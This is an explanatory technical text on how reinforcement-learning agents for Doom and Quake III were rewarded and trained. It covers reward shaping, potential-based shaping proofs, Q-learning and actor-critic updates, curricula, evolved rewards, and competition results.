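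The organisers disabled crouching in 2017, reasoning that it gave an enormous advantage for a single hard-coded key press, though they would have considered it an achievement if an agent had learned to crouch effectively on its own. That year Arnold4 died 220 times on the second track. Other changes included smaller maps and some opponents that could aim vertically. The organisers entered IntelAct again for comparison, and its results give a rough idea of how much these changes mattered. Its deaths tripled, from 83 to 247, while the Arnold bots' deaths rose 44-fold. The comparison isn't exact because Arnold4 was a modified bot, but crouching had clearly provided most of the original's protection.

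Videos of a match can't reveal such rules. It is more reliable to compare the bot's behaviour with the list of actions its network can output. If crouching is not on the list, the network can't have learned when to do it. This check is less conclusive for behaviour like Marvin's aiming, because the network and a hand-written rule could produce the same movement. An observer would then need a record of which one made each choice.

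### Full keyboard and mouse control

A model meant for many games can't rely on a short list of actions chosen for one of them. *Pixels to Play* (Yue, Green and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that controls the full keyboard and mouse, can press up to four keys at once and makes 20 decisions a second. On a keyboard with 100 keys, pressing up to four at once allows about 4.1 million combinations, even without the mouse. The model learned from recordings of human play instead of rewards.

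The model builds each action in parts, so it does not need a separate output for every combination. It chooses each part based on the parts already chosen, and it selects mouse movements from a list of fixed amounts. This lets it learn to pair a left step with a right turn and a right step with a left turn, which it could not do if it chose the parts independently. The network has to run once for each part, but the model still plays in real time on a single high-end consumer graphics card.

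The model has to learn to hold a key down. People often keep a key pressed for many frames, so a model that can see its previous action can predict the next one well by copying it. Yue and colleagues report that their model scored well on recorded games but played poorly until they hid its earlier actions. It then reached roughly the level of a human novice in most of the simple games they had trained it on.

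## Rewards for kills and deaths

An agent that learns by trial and error, rather than by copying recordings of people, needs rewards, so its designer has to assign a number to every event that earns one. Only these rewards change the network's weights. They can differ from the match score, which decides who wins, and both can differ from what the designer wants, which is usually a bot that plays well.

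### Score against reward

Hafner's reward and the basic part of F1's reward both differ from the frag count that decided the Doom competitions.

| Event | Frag count | F1's basic reward | Hafner's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent kills an opponent | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| An opponent kills the agent | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| The agent kills itself | −1 | −1 | 0 |

In 2016, a bot killed by an opponent lost only a little time. According to Wydmuch and colleagues, it returned to the map immediately, as far as possible from the other players, and was invulnerable for the first two seconds. It also came back with fresh ammunition, so dying was a quick way to reload for a bot that had run out. The main drawback was that the killer gained a frag.

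F1's designers set a reward of −1 for every death. On the first track in 2016, kills minus all deaths came to 184 for F1 and 315 for Arnold. F1 won by the official score but would have lost to Arnold by the basic reward it was trained with. Arnold's higher total doesn't show that its training was better, because its hard-coded crouching probably prevented many deaths.

In 2017 the organisers added a ten-second wait after each death to encourage survival "instead of reckless killing" and to limit the frags that strong bots collected from weak ones. The score was still kills minus suicides, but each death now used up match time. Marvin won the first track by 248 frags to Arnold2's 245. Marvin, which collected far more medikits and armour than any other bot, died 213 times in 100 minutes and spent about 36 minutes waiting. Arnold2 died 291 times and waited for about 49 minutes. Arnold2 made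 4.8 frags per minute in play and Marvin made 3.8, so Arnold2 would probably have won if bots had returned instantly.

Good play itself is harder to measure. Lample and Chaplot judged Arnold mainly by its ratio of kills to deaths. They recognised that an agent can improve this ratio by staying in one place and waiting for victims, so they also reported the number of kills.

### Why kills alone are too rare

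The simplest reward would be the score, but nearly every action would then earn 0. Even the finished F1 made only about ten frags in a two-minute match on the competition map. Such a match contains 1,050 to 1,400 decisions, depending on how one counts the skipped frames, so about 99 decisions in 100 brought no kill. An untrained agent rarely gets a kill, and until it does, it has no information about which of its actions were good.

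The agent's few rewards arrive late. Arnold's main weapon on the first track was a rocket launcher, and a rocket takes time to cross a room. By the time it hits, the agent has made several more decisions, and the +1 follows the most recent one. Lample and Chaplot describe both the scarcity and the delay. If the score had been the only reward, almost none of the million frames in Arnold's training memory would have carried a reward, and those that did would seldom have shown the action responsible.

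One remedy is to make kills easier, which makes rewards more frequent without changing what earns them. Wu and Tian trained F1 first on the square arena, against bots at eight levels of difficulty. At the lowest level, the bots moved at a fifth of full speed, had 40 health points instead of 100 and carried pistols, while F1 always had a rocket launcher. Training shifted towards harder levels when the agent made more than ten frags. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Doom using Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Papoudakis, Chatzidimitriou and Mitkas, 2018) trained its fighting network on maps with many monsters.

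The other remedy is reward shaping, which adds small rewards for events that usually lead to kills, such as picking up ammunition. Papoudakis and colleagues considered shaping necessary to train their agents. Wu and Tian used it too, but they didn't test a version of F1 trained without the extra rewards, so it is unclear how much these contributed.

Recent work on another game suggests that shaping may matter less when there is plenty of computing power. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game that reached superhuman play with a reward only for winning or losing, even though its practice games averaged about 730 turns. In a smaller experiment with four shaped runs and four unshaped ones, the shaped runs led by an average of 150 Elo points (the rating scale used in chess) after 24 hours of training. After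 48 hours the lead had fallen to 90 points, and the best unshaped run had overtaken two of the shaped ones. However, this agent learned by playing against itself, so every decided game had a winner even when both sides played badly, whereas a Doom agent that learns against bots may play many matches without a kill.

### F1's reward table

F1's full reward has nine terms. The table compares it with the reward Huang used in 2024 for agents in a similar deathmatch. Huang's reward follows earlier work on the same maps.

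| Event | F1 | Huang's agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kill | +1 | +1 |
| Death | −1 | −1 |
| Any action ("living") | −0.008 | 0 |
| Losing health | −0.05 per unit | −0.01 per point |
| Picking up health | +0.04 per unit | +0.02 per point |
| Using ammunition | −0.04 per unit | −0.01 per unit |
| Picking up ammunition | +0.15 per unit | +0.02 per unit |
| Hardly moving | −0.03 per action | −0.0025 per action |
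| Moving | +0.00009 per unit of distance | +0.00005 per action |
| Damaging an enemy | none | +0.01 per point |

F1 also received an extra reward, of unstated size, for picking up ammunition when it had almost run out. "Hardly moving" means covering less than a set distance since the last action. The threshold was 8 units for F1 in the arena, 15 for F1 on the competition map, and 3 for Huang's agents.

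An F1 agent that stood still lost 0.008 for living and 0.03 for not moving, or 0.038 per action. About 26 idle actions, or two to three seconds of play, therefore cancelled the reward of 1 for a kill. Huang's agents could stand still for 400 actions, or about 46 seconds, before losing as much. F1 could press only one button at a time, so turning and firing also counted as standing still once the agent had stopped sliding from its last step. The penalty therefore applied to careful aiming as well as idleness.

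The size of the health terms depends on what a "unit" is, which Wu and Tian do not define. If a unit is one health point, an agent that goes from 100 points to zero loses 100 × 0.05 = 5 in reward, on top of the penalty of 1 for dying. An agent that killed one opponent for each of its own deaths would then lose a net 5 in reward per exchange. If a unit is the whole health bar, losing all of it subtracts only 0.05, which the agent can almost ignore.

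One of the lower value estimates that Wu and Tian report for F1 was −0.44, when it had run out of ammunition and met an enemy at a corner. If each health point lost reduced the reward by 0.05, an unarmed agent facing death from full health should expect to lose nearly 6. The smaller estimate suggests that a unit was larger than a health point, or that the program rescaled the rewards. However, F1 may have been likely to escape, or the network's estimate may have been wrong.

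The same uncertainty affects ammunition. If a unit is one round, the agent loses 0.04 when it fires a rocket and gains 0.15 when it picks up another, a net gain of 0.11. Wasting ten rockets and replacing them would earn 1.10, more than a kill. Later rewards count for less, but at F1's discount factor of 0.99 the agent still gains overall if it picks up the replacement within about 130 actions. F1 rarely collected ammunition, so it evidently did not learn to exploit this.

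### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ammunition is useful because it leads to kills. Once it has a reward of its own, an agent may do better by collecting ammunition than by killing anyone. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that can't cause this problem. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then:

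F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent gains extra reward by moving to a better state and loses that reward if it returns. By the theorem, the same policies are optimal with and without the extra reward.

A short proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode. Suppose the game passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The discounted extra rewards are:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

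The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). For an episode of N steps, the remainder is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the final state has a potential of zero, the shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence this amount, because the starting state comes before its first action. Every policy's return from the same start therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best. The argument doesn't depend on what the agent can see, so it also holds when the agent sees only the screen.

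The condition that the final state must have zero potential is easy to miss. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent can end the episode in one of two states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent compares 1,000γ with 100 + 10γ, so it prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. Setting both final potentials to zero removes the problem. In a timed deathmatch, any state can be the last, so the program has to set the potential to zero in whichever state the match ends.

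Ng and colleagues also proved that for any other form of F, there is some game in which the extra reward changes the best policy. In a well-known case, an agent riding a simulated bicycle received a reward for heading towards the goal and no penalty for turning back, so it kept circling its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016) quotes the researchers who trained the agent in lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

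In Klassen's simplified version, the agent loses 1 point for every move and gains a bonus of 3 for a move towards the goal. One step forward and one step back therefore earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the agent can repeat this forever. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the agent loses an extra 3 points for the step back. The round trip then totals 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without a bonus.

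This kind of shaping doesn't change the best policy, but it helps the agent find that policy sooner. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning methods, adding the extra reward has the same effect as starting with estimates of the return that already include the potential. The potential is in effect the designer's first guess at the value function, and a better guess leaves the agent less to learn.

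### F1's terms against the theorem

A simple way to test a shaping term is to add up the reward it gives over a round trip that returns the game to its starting state. If the term is potential-based, the total is zero, ignoring discounting.

F1's health terms fail this test. A unit lost and regained gives −0.05 + 0.04 = −0.01, so losing and recovering 100 units brings the same penalty as a death. F1 could not gain reward from this loop, but the terms penalized getting hurt more than the kill and death rewards alone would have. Huang's health terms fail in the opposite direction. An agent that loses 100 health points and picks up 100 gains a full point of reward, the same as for a kill.

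The ammunition terms fail for both designs, with a net reward of 0.11 per unit for F1 and 0.01 for Huang's agents. F1's movement reward has the same flaw as the bicycle's, because an agent that runs 1,000 units around a pillar and back to its starting point receives 0.09. Lample and Chaplot gave Arnold's exploring network a similar reward for distance travelled and found that the agent explored faster and stopped turning in circles. A potential-based reward would not have had quite the same effect, because it would have favoured particular places over movement in general.

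The living penalty fits the formula for potential-based shaping. If every state has a potential of 0.8, the formula gives 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.008 for every action, which is F1's value. In a match of fixed length, the agent receives this penalty at every step whatever it does, so the penalty can't serve Wu and Tian's purpose of making exploring more attractive than hiding. It would matter if a training episode ended when the agent died. An endless series of these penalties adds up to −0.8 at F1's discount factor, so an early death would spare the agent up to 0.8 and cancel most of the penalty for dying.

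A reward term that fails the test loses the guarantee, but it can still be useful. F1 won its track with such terms, and a designer may accept a slightly different best policy in exchange for one that the agent can learn in a few days. The theorem also compares the shaped reward only with the original reward, which for F1 was +1 for a kill and −1 for a death. Perfect shaping would have preserved the best policy for that reward, but that policy still differs from the best policy for frags. Huang dealt with this difference more directly by training several agents of each kind and choosing among them by frags instead of reward.

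### The ammunition penalty

Lample and Chaplot's early agents kept firing under a small ammunition penalty and never fired under a large one. A made-up example shows why there may have been no right size in between. Suppose a kill is worth 1, an enemy is in view a fifth of the time, and a shot has a 25% chance of a kill when an enemy is in view and no chance otherwise. If the network can't recognise enemies, it can't choose when to fire, so a shot has a 5% chance of a kill on average and is worth 0.05. With a penalty of 0.04, the average reward per shot is 0.01 and the best policy is to fire all the time, but raising the penalty to 0.06 makes the average reward -0.01, and the best policy is then never to fire.

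If the network can recognise enemies, either penalty works. With the larger penalty, a shot at a visible enemy is worth 0.25 − 0.06 = 0.19, and a shot at nothing is worth −0.06. This is consistent with Arnold's final design, which kept a penalty for shooting but added the enemy signal to the training.

Another possible explanation for the agents that never fired is that an untrained agent misses nearly every shot, so a large penalty may make it give up firing before it has learned to aim. Lample and Chaplot's results don't rule this out, and both effects may have contributed.

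### Putting a price on getting hurt

A health penalty can cause similar trouble, because an agent that loses more reward from a fight than it gains from the kill does best by avoiding fights. Bhatti and colleagues considered this when they chose the reward for their map-assisted agent, in which a health point counted for a hundredth of a kill. They wanted the agent to live longer without favouring staying healthy over killing, so they made the health part zero-sum, meaning that losing thirty points and then regaining them adds up to zero reward.

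If the agent starts with 100 health points, its rewards for health changes add up to −1 in any episode that ends in death, however many fights it has been in. With a discount factor of 0.99, a death 100 steps away counts for 0.37 of a death now, so the agent still has some reason to put it off. Strictly speaking, this reward isn't potential-based, because it leaves out the discount factor γ that the formula for potential-based rewards includes.

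Another option is to avoid choosing a number for damage. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents for Hollow Knight, a two-dimensional action game. Most earlier agents for this game received +1 for hitting an enemy and −1 for taking damage. The new agents kept the +1 but replaced the −1 by treating every hit they took as the end of the game during training, although play continued. This worked considerably better, especially against a harder opponent.

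With this method, a hit takes away all the reward the agent could otherwise have expected from the rest of the game, which might be 0.2 points for a beginner and 10 for an expert. A beginner can therefore attack freely while it learns, and the pressure to avoid damage grows with its skill. Dying had a similar effect on Hafner's Doom agent. In a deathmatch, however, a player can lose health many times without much harm, so treating every minor hit as the end of the game would probably make an agent too cautious.

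### Clipping rewards to −1, 0 and +1

For their Atari agents, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with +1 and every negative one with −1. Games award points on very different scales, and this clipping let the same training settings work for all of them. But it also kept the agents from distinguishing large rewards from small ones.

A reward of +1 for a kill and −1 for a death already uses the values that clipping produces, so clipping would change it only in rare cases, such as when a rocket kills two opponents at once. Clipping would ruin F1's full reward, because an idle action would receive −1 instead of −0.038, enough to cancel a kill. An ordinary step forward would usually receive −1 too, because the living penalty is normally larger than the reward for the distance covered.

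ViZDoom's own tasks have the same problem. Ouyang and colleagues list the current rules for ten maps. In Deadly Corridor, the agent earns points for its forward position and 1,000 for reaching the armour, and loses 100 for dying. In Defend the Center, it earns 1 for a kill and loses 1 for dying. After clipping, a death in Deadly Corridor would count as much as the armour. To compare results across maps, Ouyang and colleagues instead divide the return on each map by a fixed number, such as 1,000 for Deadly Corridor and 10 for Defend the Center. This brings the totals to a similar scale and keeps the proportions between rewards within each map.

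Papoudakis and colleagues found another use for the sign of the reward. Their agents learned from rewards of different sizes, including −0.02 for a missed shot and +0.3 for an object. Each network also had an extra output that predicted from the last three frames only whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. The exploring network received negative rewards only for losing health or dying, so a negative prediction suggested that an enemy was near, and the program then handed control to the fighting network. This prediction served much the same purpose as Arnold's enemy detector, but it didn't rely on the engine's report of which enemies were in view.

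### Rewards written by language models

People chose nearly all the numbers in these tables by judgement and trial and error. DeepMind's Quake III agents are an exception, since their rewards evolved across a population of agents. Since at least 2023, researchers have also used language models to design rewards.

Some systems have the language model write the whole reward function as a program. *RF-Agent* (2026) tells the model that it is a "reward engineer" and asks for code that calculates a reward from variables such as an object's position. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) adds automatic checks. One language model lists what each number in the system's state means, a second writes several candidate functions, and a test program runs them and sends back any that fail. These first tests check that the code runs and returns a number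 of the right type, so F1's ammunition terms would pass them easily.

In a narrower approach, people choose which events the reward covers and a language model sets only their weights. Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025), in *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, tested this on a racing game at Electronic Arts. The reward was a weighted sum of terms for speed, leaving the track and position on the road. OpenAI's o3 model proposed the weights, the program trained an agent with them, and the model then revised them using statistics on how the agent had driven. A human expert did the same job with the same statistics. Neither the expert nor the model could watch the car.

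| Weights | Laps completed, language model | Laps completed, human expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First guess | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| After 1 revision | 73.6% | 13.6% |
| After 2 | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| After 3 | 72.4% | 86.8% |
| After 4 | 76.8% | 93.6% |
| After 5 | 80.4% | 26.0% |

The language model improved faster at first, but the expert reached a higher peak. The expert's last revision then undid most of the gain, which shows how sensitive an agent can be to a few weights. The comparison covered only one language model, one expert and one racetrack, so it can't establish which is generally better at the job.

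F1's reward is also a weighted sum, so the method would carry over to a shooter with little change. It would be slow, because every revision requires a new training run and F1 took several days to reach a decent level. As *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) points out, a language model that designs rewards works only during training, so the finished agent can't use it to adapt to a particular opponent during a match. People would also still have to choose the statistics. If these included kills but left out suicides, the language model could not detect that a bot with many kills was also blowing itself up.

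## How rewards change the network

A learning algorithm uses rewards to change the network's weights. Arnold used deep Q-learning, F1 used an actor-critic method, and most other Doom bots of 2016 and 2017 used one of the two. Both methods must account for the delay between an action and its reward.

### Credit assignment

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions earned a reward. Suppose an agent makes seven decisions a second. It turns towards an opponent, fires a rocket two decisions later, and keeps stepping sideways while the rocket is in the air. The rocket hits seven decisions after the shot, so the reward of +1 comes right after a sidestep rather than right after the shot.

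The return spreads this reward over the earlier decisions. With a discount factor of 0.99, the kill's reward is weighted by 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.93 in the return for the shot and by 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.91 in the return for the turn. For a decision 100 steps before the kill, the weight is still 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. Discounting depends only on time, so an irrelevant sidestep just before the hit gets more credit than the turn that aimed the rocket.

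The network needs thousands of kills to learn which actions helped cause them. Kills follow well-aimed turns more often than badly aimed ones, while a sidestep after the shot makes little difference to whether the rocket hits. Averaged over many fights, the returns for well-aimed turns become clearly higher than those for badly aimed ones. The need for so many fights is one reason training takes millions of decisions.

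### Deep Q-learning

In Q-learning, the network estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible from then on. After each action, the program compares the estimate with a target:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is the network's highest estimate for any action there. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the square of the error, y − Q(s, a).

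The table shows two updates for an agent that gets a reward of +1 for a kill and −1 for a death. The estimates are made up, and each update moves the old estimate a tenth of the way to the target.

| | After a kill | After a death |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last action | step left | step forward |
| Old estimate | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Reward | +1 | −1 |
| Best estimate for the next situation | 0.50 | none, because the episode ends |
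| Target | 1 + 0.99 × 0.50 = 1.495 | −1 |
| Error | 0.895 | −1.30 |
| New estimate | 0.69 | 0.17 |

If the reward for dying were 0, as it was for Hafner's agent, the target after the death would be 0 and the estimate would still fall, from 0.30 to 0.27.

The program calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the error, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. The network uses the same weights for every image instead of storing a separate entry for each situation, so an update after one kill also changes the estimates for other screens, especially similar ones.

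The kill in the table raised the estimate for stepping left just before the hit. When the program next trains on the decision before that one, the target includes this higher estimate, so the earlier decision's estimate rises too. Credit moves back one decision at a time, so it takes at least nine more updates to reach the turn that aimed the rocket.

A replay memory makes these repeated updates possible. It stores each observation with the action, the reward and the next observation, and the program trains on random samples from it. Lample and Chaplot updated Arnold's weights after every four steps, using 32 samples each time, so the program used each stored step about eight times on average. A rare kill could therefore contribute to several updates. Random sampling also keeps the program from training on a run of nearly identical frames.

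Like Hafner's first version, Arnold made random moves during training. The random share of its actions fell steadily from 100% to 10% over the first million steps, or about 40 hours of play, and stayed there for the rest of training.

### F1's actor-critic update

An actor-critic method trains a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) together. In F1, the two share most of their weights. The critic learns to predict the return, and the actor's weights, w, change by this rule:

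w ← w + α(Gₜ − V(sₜ))∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) + β∇H(π(·|sₜ))

The symbol ∇ gives the direction of weight change that increases the quantity after it fastest, and α and β set the step sizes. The advantage, Gₜ − V(sₜ), measures how much better or worse things went than the critic predicted. A positive advantage makes the action more likely in similar situations, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the critic estimates a return of 0.40, the policy gives "attack" a probability of 0.3, and the agent attacks and gets a kill. If we ignore later rewards, the return is 1 and the advantage is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. The network computes a raw score for each action, then converts the scores to probabilities. The update raises the score for "attack" in proportion to 0.60 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.42 and lowers the score for another action with probability 0.2 in proportion to 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.12.

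The same kill has much less effect if the critic already predicts a high return. The highest estimate that Wu and Tian report for F1 is 0.97, when a rocket was about to hit an enemy. A return of 1 then gives an advantage of only 0.03. Similarly, a death changes the policy more when it is unexpected. Wu and Tian report a low estimate of −0.44 when F1 was out of ammunition and had met an enemy. If F1 died at once, the return would be about −1 and the advantage about −0.56. The same death in a situation with an estimate of 0.40 would give an advantage of about −1.40.

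H in the last term is the entropy, −Σ π log π, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. For F1's six actions, the entropy is 1.79 when all are equally likely and 0.28 when one has probability 0.95 and the others 0.01 each. The term counteracts a weakness of the method that Wu and Tian describe as the actor and critic "living in their own realities". Once the policy settles on a few actions, the agent sees only what those actions lead to, and the critic learns to predict only that.

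They found the entropy term critical but not enough. During training, they also had the program act randomly on 10% of frames and multiplied the network's raw scores by 0.2 before converting them to probabilities. If two actions' scores differ by 5, the program would normally choose the higher-scoring action 148 times as often as the other. With the multiplication, it chooses that action only 2.7 times as often.

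F1 trained on 255 copies of Doom running at once instead of using a replay memory, so each batch of training examples came from many unrelated moments. The final bot trained on about 3 million batches of 128 decisions, or about 384 million decisions. If the program used each decision once, as is normal for this method, that is more than a year of continuous play.

### A number instead of a goal

In both update rules, the reward is only a number, and neither rule describes what the designer wants, such as kills. If a bug in the scoring code gave +1 for opening a door, the same rules would train the agent to open doors, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake.

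The training program used the reward to change the weights of Arnold and F1, but the networks did not receive it as an input. Their inputs were images and a few figures such as ammunition. DeepMind's Quake III agent does receive its previous reward as an input, but this is also just a number. An instruction to kill opponents and stay alive would rule out some behaviour that the agent had never tried, whereas a reward can only strengthen or weaken what the agent has done, along with whatever else depends on the same weights.

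### F1's curriculum

F1's training against gradually stronger bots is an example of a curriculum, a series of tasks of increasing difficulty. When Wu and Tian instead trained an agent directly on the competition map against eight built-in bots, it did not learn to play sensibly. These were the eight levels on the square arena:

| Level | Opponents' speed, compared with normal | Opponents' health | Opponents' weapon |
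| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2 | 40 | pistol |
| 1 | 0.2 | 40 | rocket launcher |
| 2 | 0.4 | 40 | rocket launcher |
| 3 | 0.4 | 60 | rocket launcher |
| 4 | 0.6 | 60 | rocket launcher |
| 5 | 0.8 | 60 | rocket launcher |
| 6 | 0.8 | 80 | rocket launcher |
| 7 | 1.0 | 100 | rocket launcher |

Each copy of the game drew its level at random, and the odds shifted back towards easier levels if the agent did badly. Agents from later stages also did better against the weak opponents, so they had not forgotten what they learned earlier. An agent could learn in the arena without the curriculum, but more slowly.

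Training then moved to the competition map. In an internal tournament on that map, a version trained only in the arena averaged 3.56 frags, compared with 8.58 for a version trained on both maps and 0.48 for Doom's built-in bots. Skills learned in the arena carried over, but more than half of the final score depended on practice on the competition map.

### Training a population for Capture the Flag

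A designer has to build a curriculum by hand, and its opponents can be no stronger than the best available bot. In self-play, the agent's opponents are copies of itself, so they improve as it does. Jaderberg and colleagues note that self-play can be unstable. For Capture the Flag, they instead trained 30 different agents at once, which played with and against one another in teams of two.

Each match lasted five minutes, or 4,500 decisions, on a randomly generated map. The matchmaking program favoured players of similar skill. It was about seven times as likely to choose an opponent that the agent would beat half the time as one it would beat 83% of the time, and about 90 times as likely as one it would always beat. Close matches are useful because an uncertain result gives more information about how well each side played. Every agent trained for about 450,000 matches, or more than four years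 of continuous play.

Although the aim was to win, agents rewarded only for the result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) learned nothing. The discount factor of 0.99 helps explain why. One minute before the end, 900 decisions remain, so a win is discounted to 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about 0.0001, of its full value. At the start of the match, it is discounted to almost nothing.

### Rewards that evolved

The agents therefore also needed rewards during the match. Quake III awards points for some events, and the researchers used 13 kinds of event. Each agent had its own reward size for each kind, which started at a random value between 0.1 and 10 and then evolved.

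| Event | Quake III's own points | Sign of the agents' reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent captures the flag | 6 | + |
| A teammate captures the flag | 5 | + |
| The agent tags an opponent who has the flag | 2 | + |
| The agent picks up the flag, returns its own flag, or tags an opponent without the flag | 1 each | + |
| A teammate picks up or returns a flag | 0 | + |
| An opponent tags the agent, with or without the flag | 0 | − |
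| The opponents capture, pick up or return a flag | 0 | − |

Within its matches, each agent learned by an actor-critic method to maximise its own rewards. From time to time, the training program also compared two agents by their Elo ratings. If the stronger agent's estimated chance of winning reached 70%, the weaker one copied its weights, rewards and training settings. Each copied number then had a 5% chance of going up or down by a fifth. An agent played at least 1,000 matches between changes. Reward values that led to wins therefore spread through the population, while those that produced high reward totals but few wins disappeared.

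Early in training, the agents' reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large. It later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing team's capture both doubled. A fixed reward table like F1's can't change in this way as an agent improves.

In *Capture the Flag*, an update on the work, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) write that the agents learned from a single signal per match, whether their team had won. This slightly overstates the case, because the researchers chose which events could carry a reward and whether that reward was positive or negative. Evolution could never reverse a reward's sign, because it raised or lowered the number by a fifth. It did replace hand-tuning of the rewards' sizes, which is still a real gain, since agents that used Quake III's own points ended up weaker than strong human players.

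### Two timescales of memory

The agent has two recurrent networks. The fast one updates at every decision, 15 times a second. The slow one updates once every 5 to 20 decisions, or every 0.3 to 1.3 seconds, and this interval also evolved. Both can use an additional memory that stores information from earlier in the match.

The slow network predicts a range of values for a set of internal numbers over the next few decisions. The fast network then revises the prediction as each new image arrives, and the agent's action depends on the revised numbers. During training, the agent's objective is roughly:

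expected return − difference between the fast network's revision and the slow network's prediction

A revision is worthwhile only if it improves the return by more than the penalty. The penalty encourages consistent sequences of actions and trains the slow network to predict what will matter next.

Jaderberg and colleagues compared versions of the agent on a task without opponents, in which two copies worked together to fetch as many flags as possible. None of the versions had trained on this task.

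| Version | Flags per match |
| --- | --- |
| Self-play with Quake III's own points | 9 |
| Population training with the same points | 14 |
| Population training with evolved rewards | 23 |
| The same with two timescales and the additional memory | 37 |

Each addition helped, and the last one increased the flag count the most. The task tests navigation and cooperation but not combat, so each addition may help by a different amount in full matches.

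### The tournament against people

Forty people with experience of first-person games played in random teams with and against the agents, on maps that neither had seen before. The organisers did not tell them which players were agents, and nobody could communicate. A team of two people captured on average 16 fewer flags per match than a team of two agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and their chance of winning was then 5%. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than other people.

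The agents passed the average human rating after about 100,000 training matches (about one year of play) and the rating of the best fifth of the participants after about 180,000 (about 1.7 years). The participants had only two practice matches in this version of the game before their seven tournament matches.

The agents also reacted faster than people, attempting to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for people. When the researchers discarded some of the agents' tags, reducing their accuracy from 80% to 40%, the agents still won about 90% of matches against medium-strength bots. The researchers later trained new agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds. Jaderberg and colleagues report that strong players won only 21% of matches against these agents, and intermediate players 12%.

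In a separate test that gave people more time to prepare, two professional games testers played together against a fixed pair of the original agents, on one complicated map that was new to the agents. After six hours, the testers could win consistently. They had studied and mapped the agents' favourite routes, and they talked to each other to coordinate captures that avoided those routes. When the map changed every match, they won only 25% of the time and drew 6.3%, even after twelve hours of practice in all. The agents were therefore better than these testers on unfamiliar maps, but people could learn their habits, and the agents' weights did not change in response.

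### The Doom competitions

Wydmuch and colleagues give these leading results for the two competitions, in frags:

| Contest | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016, known map | F1, 559 | Arnold, 413 | Clyde, 393 |
| 2016, unknown maps | IntelAct, 256 | Arnold, 164 | TUHO, 51 |
| 2017, known map | Marvin, 248 | Arnold2, 245 | Axon, 215 |
| 2017, unknown maps | Arnold4, 275 | YanShi, 273 | IntelAct, 221 |

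F1 won ten of its eleven matches in 2016, so its first place is secure. The organisers doubt that Arnold would finish ahead of Clyde again if the matches were repeated, and the 2017 leads of two and three frags are even smaller. Scores from different years aren't comparable, because the 2017 contest was shorter and made bots wait after dying. But the organisers entered F1 on the known map in 2017, and it came fifth with 164 frags, so the best bots had improved.

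Marvin and Axon learned basic skills by imitating recordings of people before they were trained with rewards. Axon then practised separate skills and finally played against F1. IntelAct learned to predict future measurements, such as its health, instead of a single return.

All the bots still wasted many shots. On the known map in 2017, another player was in view for only 52% of Marvin's shots and 64% of Arnold2's. The highest figure on the unknown maps was YanShi's 76%. People, by comparison, rarely fire without seeing an enemy. Some bots also fired wildly at walls with particular textures.

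### Was Arnold better than people?

Lample and Chaplot concluded that Arnold outperformed human players by a substantial margin. They compared the agent with the average of 20 people on the known map. In one test, Arnold and the people played separately against ten built-in bots for three minutes. In the other, they played against each other for five minutes.

| | People, against bots | Arnold, against bots | People, against Arnold | Arnold, against people |
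| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kills | 12.6 | 27.6 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| Deaths | 8.3 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 6.0 |
| Suicides | 3.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Frags | 9.0 | 25.6 | 2.3 | 7.5 |

Wydmuch and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the 2017 bots. One of the organisers could consistently beat them all by a considerable margin, though it took effort and focus.

Both results can be true because they concern different people. In the test against bots, 43% of the 20 players' deaths came from blowing themselves up, which suggests that many had little practice with Doom's rocket launcher. In the direct matches, Arnold led in kills by 8.0 to 5.5, and suicides account for about half of its lead in frags. Arnold had also trained on this map, and a person has little time to discover a bot's weaknesses in a match of a few minutes. The organiser had helped to create ViZDoom and knew the bots well.

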